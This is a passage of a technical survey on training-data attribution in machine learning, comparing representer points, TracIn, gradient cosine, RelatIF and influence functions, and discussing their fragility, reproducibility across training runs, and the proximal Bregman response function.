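class scores = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ)

Each term is the weight αᵢ times the similarity between the two sets of features. The weight has one entry per class. With the usual loss for classifiers, the entry for the example's recorded label is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability the model gives that label. Examples that the model fits badly therefore count for more, as they do with influence functions. The representer points for a prediction are the examples with the largest terms, so they need both a large weight and similar features.

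A positive term raises the score of the class in question, and a negative term lowers it. These signs don't always match proponents and opponents, which are defined by their effect on the loss. If the model wrongly classifies an antelope as a deer, an example that raises the score for "deer" increases the loss on the correct label.

In the five-point example the only feature is *x* = 1. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the best θ from 0.6 to 0.5. Since 2λ*n* is 1, each weight is the label minus 0.5. Each correct point therefore contributes +0.5, and the wrong point contributes −1.5. These contributions sum to 0.5, the model's output.

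The contributions are a poor guide to the effect of removing a point. Refitting without the wrong point raises the output from 0.5 to 0.83, an increase of 0.33, far less than the 1.5 its contribution might suggest. The contributions also depend on the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the output is 0.59, but each correct point contributes about +4.1 and the wrong one about −15.9. The model has hardly changed, but the contributions are roughly ten times as large and nearly cancel.

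Most networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. For an existing model, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer with the penalty, using the original model's outputs as targets instead of the labels. For an image classifier, this took less than a minute, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the old ones. But the weights then reflect the gap between the new and old outputs, so a wrong label affects them only through what the original model learned from it. Garima and colleagues also object that the retrained layer belongs to a different model, so its explanations may not be faithful to the original. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that one could class the method as a feature of the model's design, since it depends on a regularized last layer.

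The main advantage of representer points is speed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Yeh and colleagues needed 7 seconds to retrain the last layer and then 0.1 seconds per test image. Influence functions took an average of 267 seconds per image. For more than 30% of the test images, influence functions also gave every training image a score of exactly zero. Their scores depend on the test image's loss gradient, which can be almost zero when the prediction is confident. Representer points use the test image's features instead.

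Yeh and colleagues used the method to examine a classifier of animal photographs that had misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. These four images contained antelopes but were labeled for another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. The labels plausibly explain the errors, which might be fixed by, for example, allowing several labels per image. The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because a training example has the same weight for every test case. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the highest-ranked examples can therefore be almost the same for all test cases in a class.

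### What the last layer leaves out

By the last layer, a network has combined many details of the input into features that help separate the classes. In the X-ray example, small hand bones and the "MGH" tag might both raise the same feature for "young child". A tagged test image would then look similar to all the training images of young children, with or without a tag. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a related case from security research, where some attempts to corrupt a model through its training data were visible only in the first layer.

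Four years later, the representer paper's first author examined the problem directly with some of TracIn's developers. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) describes a "cancellation effect". Almost every example produces a gradient for a widely shared parameter, and many of these gradients point in opposite directions. They mostly cancel in training, so the parameter hardly moves, but each one counts in full toward some example's score. In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases, constants that the network adds regardless of the input. The total size of the gradients was larger for these biases than for all the others combined, although the biases moved only about a sixth as far.

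To see whether this harms the scores, they computed TracIn separately for each layer, removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. Removing proponents should lower the model's output for the correct class, and removing opponents should raise it. With first-layer scores, removing proponents changed the output by −0.077 on average, and removing opponents changed it by +0.045. With last-layer scores, the changes were −0.016 and −0.032, so removing the supposed opponents lowered the output instead of raising it. Scores from all layers together did about as well as those from the first.

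The first layer of a language model holds the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. A version of TracIn restricted to this layer did 4 to 10 times better than last-layer methods in removal tests on three text classification tasks. The gradients at this layer still carry information from the higher layers, because computing them means working backward through the whole network. The tests used networks trained as a whole to classify text, and according to the 2022 paper, the results may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned.

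### Keeping the same outliers from topping every list

Before displaying the opponents of individual predictions, Garima and colleagues filtered out training examples that the model had misclassified. Such examples have large gradients, which make them strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated test cases. For a Wikipedia article on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister, the remaining opponents were articles labeled "artist" about people who were also politicians or came from political families, a pattern that would have been hard to see among the misclassified examples.

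The simplest gradient method scores a training example by taking the dot product of its loss gradient and the test example's loss gradient in the final model. This is the same as TracIn with one checkpoint and a step size of 1. The dot product equals the lengths of the two gradients times the cosine of the angle between them, so a very long gradient can give a high score even if the two barely point the same way. Dividing by both lengths leaves the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures only direction.

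Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, apply the same idea to influence functions. They limit how far the model may change and look for the example that could affect the test loss most within that limit. Giving an example extra weight ε moves the parameters by |ε| times the length of H⁻¹∇L(z), where H is the Hessian. An outlier moves them a long way, so it reaches the limit with a small ε. The score is therefore

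relative influence = (influence of *z* on *z′*) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)‖

A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses and divides by the square root of the example's self-influence.

Barshan and colleagues collected the five training images with the highest positive influence on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ordinary influence functions returned only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their recorded labels an average probability of 0.51. The two versions of RelatIF returned about 26,400 and 26,600 different images, with average probabilities of 0.91 and 0.92. For a model that predicts the origin of surnames, ordinary influence functions explained "Vasyukov" with Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Jugai". RelatIF returned names with the same ending as "Vasyukov", such as "Gasyukov" and "Tsayukov".

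Barshan and colleagues also retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images. Removing the example chosen by ordinary influence functions raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, and removing RelatIF's choice raised it by about 0.0085, a difference within the margin of error. But removing RelatIF's choice changed the parameters only about a tenth as much, so it had much less effect on the model's other predictions.

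This normalization discards information that helps find wrong labels. Without the factor 1/*n*, the wrong point in the five-point example has an influence of −0.64 on the test point, and each correct point has +0.16. After division by the size of the parameter change, the scores are −0.4 and +0.4, so the wrong point's score is no longer larger in magnitude. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging a model may want the high-loss examples that RelatIF suppresses. The normalization should help find shortcuts, since confounded examples are usually easy for the model to fit. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a similar correction for TracIn that rescales every gradient to length 1. It also avoids the inverse-Hessian calculation for every training example, which takes most of RelatIF's compute.

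### Testing the top-ranked example

Barshan and colleagues did not run a user study, though the names ending in "-kov" look convincing. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimum requirements that researchers can check without a user study.

The model randomization test compares how a trained model and a model with random parameters rank the training examples. If the rankings are alike, the explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned. The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the same class as the prediction, because few people would accept a picture of a dog as the reason for predicting "cat". For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged a dataset's original classes into two large ones and trained a model on those. If cats and trucks both belong to class A, the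 top example for a cat should still be a cat.

The tests used six datasets of images, text and tabular data, with logistic regression and mostly small neural networks. All the gradient methods passed the randomization test. The table shows how often each method passed the other two tests, averaged over the datasets and models.

| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.37 | 0.31 |
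| RelatIF | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | 0.89 | 0.64 |

According to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both tests, random scores would pass each one at a rate of 1/C for C equally common classes. For CIFAR-10 that rate is 0.1, and influence functions scored 0.10 on the identical class test with a small neural network. Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to a few training images with extremely large gradients, which influence functions and the dot product selected repeatedly, regardless of the test image's class.

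RelatIF removes the effect of length, but it scored only 0.12 with the same network, although Barshan and colleagues found that it chose sensible examples on CIFAR-10. The two groups trained different networks, and any score that uses the inverse Hessian also depends on how well one can approximate it. The gradient cosine doesn't need this approximation and scored 0.99.

The gradient cosine also has a built-in advantage on the identical class test. In logistic regression, it equals the cosine of the two examples' errors times the cosine of their inputs. Each error is the predicted probabilities minus the label, so its only negative entry is for the example's own class. The cosine of two errors is therefore never negative when the examples share a label, but it can be when their labels differ. The errors alone did no better than chance on the identical subclass test, so the information that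 distinguishes subclasses must come from the rest of the gradient.

These tests measure whether an explanation is plausible more than whether it is accurate. An outlier from another class may have the largest effect on a prediction, and a method that correctly reports it will fail. A method can also pass the identical class test and miss a shortcut. If the model classifies a tagged X-ray as a young child's, any X-ray of a young child would count as a success, even one without the tag. The subclass test is closer to finding a shortcut, because the tagged images form a hidden group within their class. But the best method still returned an example from the wrong group about a quarter of the time, and the groups were whole categories of objects or topics rather than images with a small mark in a corner.

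### What each method measures, needs and costs

The amount of computation also depends on how many predictions one explains. An influence function needs a new inverse-Hessian calculation for each test case, whereas the training gradients for TracIn or the cosine can be stored and reused. Representer points are the fastest, by several orders of magnitude according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, because they mostly require running the inputs through the network once.

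| Method | What the score measures | What it needs | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Change in the test loss after training without the example | The full training procedure | At least one training run per example, with repeats to average out noise |
| Influence function | Estimate of that change | A smooth loss, parameters near a minimum, and usually damping | One inverse-Hessian calculation per test case and one gradient per training example |
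| RelatIF | Influence on the test case relative to the effect on the whole model | The same as an influence function | An additional inverse-Hessian calculation per training example |
| TracIn | Share of the fall in the test loss during training | Saved checkpoints and their step sizes | One gradient per training example at each checkpoint |
| Gradient cosine | Agreement in direction between two gradients | The final model | One gradient per training example |
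| Representer points | Contribution to the score of a class | A penalized last layer at a stationary point | Retraining of the last layer, then one short dot product per training example |

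## How closely influence estimates match retraining in deep networks

Koh and Liang measured a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and retraining on a network with only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the comparison on larger networks and datasets, and concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Later researchers have asked how much of the mismatch comes from the estimates and how much from the retraining results used to judge them.

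### From 150 flowers to a million photographs

Basu and colleagues followed Koh and Liang's procedure. They scored the training examples for one test example, removed high-scoring ones in turn, and trained the network a little longer from its existing parameters each time. They compared the predicted and measured changes in the test loss mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. For data with a bell-shaped distribution, a rank correlation of 0.97 means that the estimates put about 93% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for a correlation of 0.5, 53% for 0.1, and 50% for guessing.

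Basu and colleagues first ran tests on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. They used a network with one hidden layer of five units, which was small enough for them to calculate the Hessian exactly. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97. Without weight decay it was 0.508, and they had to add damping before they could invert the Hessian. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, with a considerable drop by the eighth layer.

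They then trained Koh and Liang's small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 most influential training images mostly matched retraining well, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The match was much worse for training images at the 30th percentile of influence scores, where the scores are small and close together, so their order is harder to get right.

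For larger networks, Basu and colleagues picked the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, then retrained, leaving out each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the small network with 2,600 parameters to ResNet-50, whose ImageNet version has about 25 million.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
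|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The general decline is clear, but each number comes from one test image and only 40 training images. With a sample that small, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in 20. The 0.36 for ResNet-50 is barely distinguishable from zero, the 0.09 is not distinguishable from zero, and small differences between networks could easily be due to chance. The estimates usually did better on the highest-loss image, which is somewhat reassuring for people who use them to investigate mistakes.

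Weight decay did not always bring influence estimates closer to retraining results. Without it, the rank correlation between the two for the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image rose from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet-18 but fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for ResNet-50.

Influence estimates barely matched retraining on harder datasets. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation over several test images was 0.11. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and two test images, a kit fox and a gila monster, and retrained without each of the top 50 training images. All the correlations were below 0.15. Many of the top images still looked reasonable, such as other furry animals for the fox and spotted lizards for the gila monster, although an African elephant and a stingray also appeared. The top images can therefore look convincing even when their order says almost nothing about how retraining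 without them would change the model's predictions.

### Curvature, spare parameters and solver error

As the five-point example showed, an influence score can be wrong about how far the parameters move or how much that movement changes the test loss. Basu and colleagues looked mainly at the parameters. On Iris, they found that the predicted and actual sizes of the parameter changes differed much more in the network trained without weight decay. In an over-parameterized network, which has more parameters than the data can determine, the loss is nearly flat in some directions, and the formula predicts very large moves along them. Like damping, weight decay adds curvature in those directions, but it also constrains the retrained model, so the prediction and the result remain comparable.

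Basu and colleagues also suspect that over-parameterization helps explain why the estimates for most of the deeper networks were better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn, so a network of the same size has less spare capacity on it.

Depth seems to make influence estimates less accurate by increasing the curvature of the loss. When Basu and colleagues added layers to a network trained on Iris, the largest curvature of the loss increased and the predicted parameter changes became less accurate, especially beyond five layers. In a deeper network, raising the weight decay factor from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature substantially and increased the rank correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. But high curvature can't be the whole explanation, because a Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss, however high its curvature. The approximation fails when the curvature changes over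 the distance the parameters move, and high curvature may just be more likely to change quickly.

The solver, the algorithm that approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, seems to have mattered less. On Iris, stochastic estimation gave rank correlations only slightly below those from the exact Hessian, although the gap was wider in deeper networks. Nobody can invert the exact Hessian of a ResNet-50, so it is unknown how much of the error there comes from the solver.

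Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, argue that influence estimates fail, particularly when the training data are noisy, because the loss on held-out data curves sharply around the trained parameters. The formula's linear estimate of the change in loss is then inaccurate even if the predicted parameters are right. They propose a form of the influence function designed for models at a flat minimum of the held-out loss. If they are right, better approximations of the Hessian would not be enough to make the estimates reliable.

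### Why retraining is a noisy yardstick

ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, so each image has less than a millionth of the weight in the training loss. To see whether retraining could detect the effect of removing one image, Basu and colleagues trained the original model on all the images for two more epochs, or passes through the data, the same extra training they had given the models with one image missing. The share of test images with the correct label among the model's five best guesses barely changed, from 92.302% to 92.336%. But the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066, even though they had removed no training images.

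Extra training can change how the 50 retrained models rank by test loss only if it shifts the loss by different amounts in different models. Basu and colleagues found high variability in their retraining results. They suggest removing groups of images rather than single images, which should have effects large enough to measure.

A simple calculation shows how much damage this noise can do. Suppose the real effects of the training examples have a standard deviation of *s*, and each measurement adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Even perfect estimates would then have an expected correlation with the measurements of only

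s / √(s² + σ²)

If the noise in retraining is ten times as large as the real differences between examples, even perfect influence estimates would have a correlation of only 0.10 with the measured differences. Averaging 100 runs per example reduces the noise by a factor of ten and raises the correlation to 0.71, and 400 runs raise it to 0.89. The low correlations on ImageNet could therefore come from bad estimates or from noisy retraining measurements.

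Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, calling leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy". They argue that training draws a model at random from a distribution, and that removing one example shifts that distribution very slightly. An attribution method should therefore predict the shift, which can only be seen over many runs, rather than the result of any single run. They report that common methods can approximate the shift well. This supports the formula, but someone with a single trained model still has only one draw from the distribution.

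### A dispute over the test procedure

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the apparent fragility may come from how researchers test influence functions. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of network width or depth on the rank correlation. They point out that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests of these effects.

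Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer, and they removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues had removed the most influential ones. These differences from the original experiment could matter. On larger datasets, Epifano and colleagues also saw the decline they had questioned on Iris. Only a small, fully connected network on MNIST gave a significant correlation, and the match worsened sharply as the number of parameters grew.

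Epifano and colleagues also object to rank correlation because it ignores the size of the effects. They show two cases where the rank correlation is about 0.85. In one, the predicted and real changes matched closely except in scale, while in the other they clearly diverged. This objection matters to anyone who wants to know how much a prediction depends on an example, but less to a reviewer who only needs the right examples at the top of a list.

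Epifano and colleagues criticize the practice of continuing to train an existing model instead of retraining from scratch, and their criticism affects both uses. When they removed an image from MNIST and continued training, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. The influence formula describes changes near that minimum. Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues reply that nobody had shown this for large datasets.

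They conclude that such a flawed procedure provides no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. The same flaws weaken the evidence that the explanations are accurate, including Koh and Liang's original result, which used the same kind of retraining.

### Comparing scores from separate training runs

Researchers can test whether scores are reproducible, without knowing the true effects, by training the same network twice and comparing the scores. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, did this with a small convolutional network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 1,000 images. They changed one factor at a time, which was the random initial parameters, the order of the training data, or the batch size. For each of 200 test images, they compared the training images' scores from the two models.

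The table shows what share of the top 10% of training images the two models had in common, on average. Two random rankings would share 10%.

| Method | Different initialization | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 19% | 17% | 27% |
| Influence function | 26% | 33% | 30% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 56% | 79% | 75% |
| Representer points | 62% | 84% | 80% |
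| Gradient dot product | 59% | 82% | 76% |
| Gradient cosine | 55% | 71% | 72% |

Over the whole training set, influence functions did worse than the table suggests. When only the initialization changed, the rank correlation between the two sets of influence scores was 0.014. The correlation was 0.037 for leave-one-out retraining and between 0.66 and 0.91 for the last four methods in the table. Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian, so solver error cannot explain the instability of the influence functions. They also noticed that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot.

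Leave-one-out retraining was less reproducible than most of the methods it is supposed to check, because most handwritten 1s are near-duplicates and the measurement is mostly noise. Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining cannot serve as a gold standard for deep networks.

Their remedy is to average each score over many models with different initializations and data orders. When they compared averages from two separate groups of 20 models instead of scores from two single models, the overlap in the top 10% rose from 62% to 82% for TracIn and from 68% to 93% for representer points. It stayed at 29% for influence functions. For leave-one-out retraining it rose only from 17% to 26%, so 20 models were far too few to average out the noise.

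Reproducible scores can still be wrong. Karthikeyan and Søgaard added a small mark to 100 images of 0s and labeled them as 1s, so that the network would learn to classify marked 0s as 1s. The marked training images should then be the most influential for a marked test image. All the averaged scores identified them, but in a similar experiment with the letters A and B, only TracIn and the gradient cosine identified the marked images. Representer points failed there, although they had been among the most reproducible.

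Even a tiny change in the order of the training data can change an example's influence score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two images of one class. One of these images scored high in the run where it came first and much lower in the other. They propose calling an example influential only if a statistical test can distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it, given the usual variation between runs.

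They also show why averaging over runs may not be enough to decide which example matters more. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. The average effect is the same, but someone who retrains once should remove the first example, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

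### Scores as random variables

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat an influence score as a random variable whose value depends on the training run. They consider a score reliable if its average is large compared with its spread. They estimated both from 50 models trained on all the data and 50 trained without a given image. Each group of 50 consisted of the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs with different random initializations. They kept the datasets small enough to cover every pair of training and test images, which came to 135,000 pairs for MNIST and 250,000 for CIFAR-10.

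The p-value for each pair is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no real effect. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. For leave-one-out retraining, the p-values averaged 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. They would average about 0.5 if no training image had any effect, so a typical CIFAR-10 pair looked no different from noise.

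Most of the noise came from the initialization. When Nguyen, Seo and Oh kept the initial parameters the same and varied only the batches, the average p-value fell to 0.025 on MNIST and 0.487 on CIFAR-10. The scores also became noisier as the networks grew. With the initialization still fixed, the average p-value on MNIST rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a much larger type of image network.

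Influence functions were about as noisy as retraining, with average p-values of 0.352 and 0.575 under different initializations. The gradient cosine's average p-value on MNIST was only 0.003, which Nguyen, Seo and Oh regard as overconfidence because the effect it is supposed to estimate varied much more. In a detailed comparison on MNIST, no method's average scores correlated with the average results of retraining. The methods agreed much better with the effect of one additional training step on an example, which fits an argument that the estimates measure something different from leave-one-out retraining.

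The results were more encouraging for identifying noisy scores. For every method except the gradient cosine, pairs with a large spread in retraining also tended to have a large spread in the estimates. Pairs with little noise were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. Nguyen, Seo and Oh advise trusting attribution only for such pairs. Finding them takes repeated training, which the estimates were meant to avoid. The experiments used training sets of only 150 and 500 images, and a single image usually has even less effect in a larger dataset.

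### Changing the scores on purpose

A list of influential examples can also change while the model stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for imperceptible changes to a test image that alter the explanation but not the predicted class. They trained only the last layer of an existing network to tell roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 images.

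The attack uses the fact that the product of the inverse Hessian and a training image's gradient does not depend on the test image, which makes it easy to calculate how each pixel of the test image affects the influence score. It shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the influence of the top three training images. On average, only two of the original top five training images remained in the top five, and the scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the model became more confident that the image showed a sunflower, but the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

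Random changes of a similar size had much less effect, reducing the rank correlation to about 0.8. A blurry scan or a different camera setting could therefore still reorder a list somewhat, but probably less than a deliberate attack would.

These failures probably have little to do with approximation error, because training only the last layer is close to logistic regression, for which influence functions work well. Ghorbani and colleagues say that the explanation methods may be correctly describing a network that is sensitive to small changes in its input. Either way, someone reading the list has the problem that two images that look identical can come with different explanations.

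Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that people can manipulate influence scores through the training process. They did this for logistic regression models, including ones that used features from an image network. They point out that people may have an incentive to do so when the scores determine the value of data or serve as evidence about a model's fairness.

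Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied training in which several organizations, such as hospitals, improve a shared model without sharing their raw data. They found that one participant could greatly increase its measured contribution by adding a few synthetic examples to its local training, while the shared model's accuracy stayed about the same. These scores measure the value of all of a participant's data, so the result does not carry over directly to rankings of individual examples. Still, good accuracy does not prove that the scores are free of manipulation, which matters more when a hospital's payment depends on them than when a team is debugging its own data.

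### Would another run show the same five examples?

None of these studies compared top-five lists between full training runs. If the overlap that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found in the top 10% also applied to the top five, a new initialization would keep roughly one or two of the five examples chosen by influence functions and about three of those chosen by TracIn or representer points. The top five could be more stable than that, but perhaps only because the same outliers rank highest for many unrelated predictions.

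Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so a different list of influential examples is not always a mistake. Someone investigating an error in a deployed model needs an explanation of that model, but someone who plans to correct the data and retrain needs examples that will also matter in the next run. They can train several models with different random seeds, average the scores, and start with the examples that keep appearing. Twenty training runs are practical for many networks, and far fewer than leave-one-out retraining needs. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's tests, this approach worked well for TracIn and representer points, but not for influence functions.

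Influence scores may be more reproducible for groups of similar examples than for individual ones. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measures how well influence rankings of synthetic training tasks agree across random seeds and checkpoints in models for tabular data. Agreement was 0.85 for influence functions and 0.80 for TracIn, much higher than Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for influence functions. Combining the scores of all tasks from the same generating process raised agreement to 0.91 and 0.84.

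Influence estimates can still reveal a shortcut when the listed examples change from run to run. If hundreds of X-rays carry the same hospital tag, one run might list five of them and the next run five others, but a reader who noticed the tag would reach the same conclusion both times. A feature that recurs across lists therefore deserves more trust than any single example on them. Wrong labels are easier to confirm, since a reviewer can compare the label with the example, whatever its rank.

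## What the estimates measure, and newer ways to compute them

An influence estimate can disagree with leave-one-out retraining even when it is calculated correctly. Bae and colleagues split the disagreement into five parts and found that most of it arises because the two procedures measure different things. Other researchers have since built estimators that follow the training process step by step. Some predict the results of retraining far better, but they need much more computation and describe only one training run.

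### Five parts of the mismatch

Bae and colleagues define a series of procedures that starts with retraining from scratch and ends with the influence estimate. Each step changes one thing and accounts for one part of the mismatch between the two.

The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original starting values and continuing from the trained parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and two training points. One point requires *a* + *b* = 1, and the other, which is mislabeled, requires *a* = 1. Training reaches *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which fits both. Removing the mislabeled point and continuing training changes nothing, because the model already fits the remaining point. Training from zero without the mislabeled point gives *a* = *b* = 0.5. The mislabeled point has zero loss at the trained parameters and therefore zero gradient, so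 the influence function predicts no change, which matches continued training but not retraining from zero.

The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalizes moving the new parameters away from the trained ones. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty, so the parameters can move further. When the loss is quadratic, stopping training early has a similar effect to damping, so a damped estimate resembles the result of a limited number of further training steps.

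The non-convergence gap appears when training stops before reaching a minimum. Suppose training of the five-point model stopped at θ = 0.45, short of the best value of 0.6. Removing a correct point should lower θ, but continuing to train without it raises θ to 0.5, the average of the four remaining labels, because the extra training outweighs the effect of the removal. The influence function, calculated at 0.45, predicts a fall of 0.11. Bae and colleagues consider the extra training a nuisance and argue that, for this gap, the influence function is more useful than retraining.

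Linearization error comes from extrapolating in a straight line, which is why the formula predicted a move of 0.32 instead of 0.40 when the wrong point was removed from the fully trained model. Solver error is inaccuracy in computing the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, which can happen when stochastic estimation stops too soon.

Bae and colleagues measured the parts by deleting 20 random training examples from each dataset, one at a time. The table shows how far, on average, each change moved the models' outputs on the training data. The scale depends on the task, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

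| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
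| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For most of the networks, the last two parts were at least ten times smaller than the first three. The transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, was a partial exception because its linearization error was about a sixth as large as its proximity gap. Linearization error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the data. Stronger weight decay reduced every part of the mismatch, consistent with Basu and colleagues' results, but depth had no strong effect.

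### The proximal Bregman response function

If the first three parts reflect a different question, the remaining task is to state that question exactly. Bae and colleagues do this with the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It describes how a trained model changes when one example loses its weight while the parameters and the predictions on the training data stay close to what they were. For removing an example *z*, the new parameters are the θ that minimizes

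(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

θˢ stands for the trained parameters, f(xᵢ, θ) for the model's output on training input *i*, and λ for the damping constant. The first term replaces the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's outputs. D is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old one. When the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The second term offsets the contribution of *z* to training, and the third penalizes moving the parameters away from θˢ, with a strength set by λ.

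For the five-point model that stopped at 0.45, removing a correct point under this definition, without damping, lowers θ by 0.14. The influence function predicted a fall of 0.11, while continued training raised θ by 0.05.

Both penalties are zero at θˢ, so the trained model is the exact minimum before *z* loses any weight, even if training stopped early. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use this fact to derive the familiar influence function formula. With a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, the formula gives exactly the rate at which the PBRF solution starts to move as *z* loses weight. The estimate differs from the PBRF only because of linearization and solver error.

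Bae and colleagues then compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with the measured changes. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
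| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in 20, so the first column shows no detectable match. The linear correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. For LeNet it was 0.93, while the rank correlation was 0.52, which suggests that the estimates captured a few large effects but not the order of the small ones.

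A further test by Bae and colleagues supports the explanation for the non-convergence gap. They continued training twice, once with the example and once without, and took the difference between the results, which cancels much of the effect of the extra training. Across four datasets, this difference had a linear correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single continuation.

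### Does the PBRF serve people who need to fix data?

This substitute for retraining is probably good enough for finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images and simulated a reviewer who checked the images in order of self-influence. After checking 20% of the images, the reviewer found over 80% of the wrong labels with scores from the PBRF, and influence functions performed similarly. Checking in random order would have found about 20%.

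Random order is a weak baseline, though. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) found that gradient-based attribution was no better at detecting mislabeled examples than the length of each example's gradient or the similarity of the network's internal features.

The two-parameter model also shows how the substitute could miss an error. The wrong point scored zero because the model had fitted it perfectly, but retraining from scratch without it would have given a different model. The usual classifier loss never reaches exactly zero, so a memorized wrong label may still rank above the correct ones, but its score can shrink as training continues.

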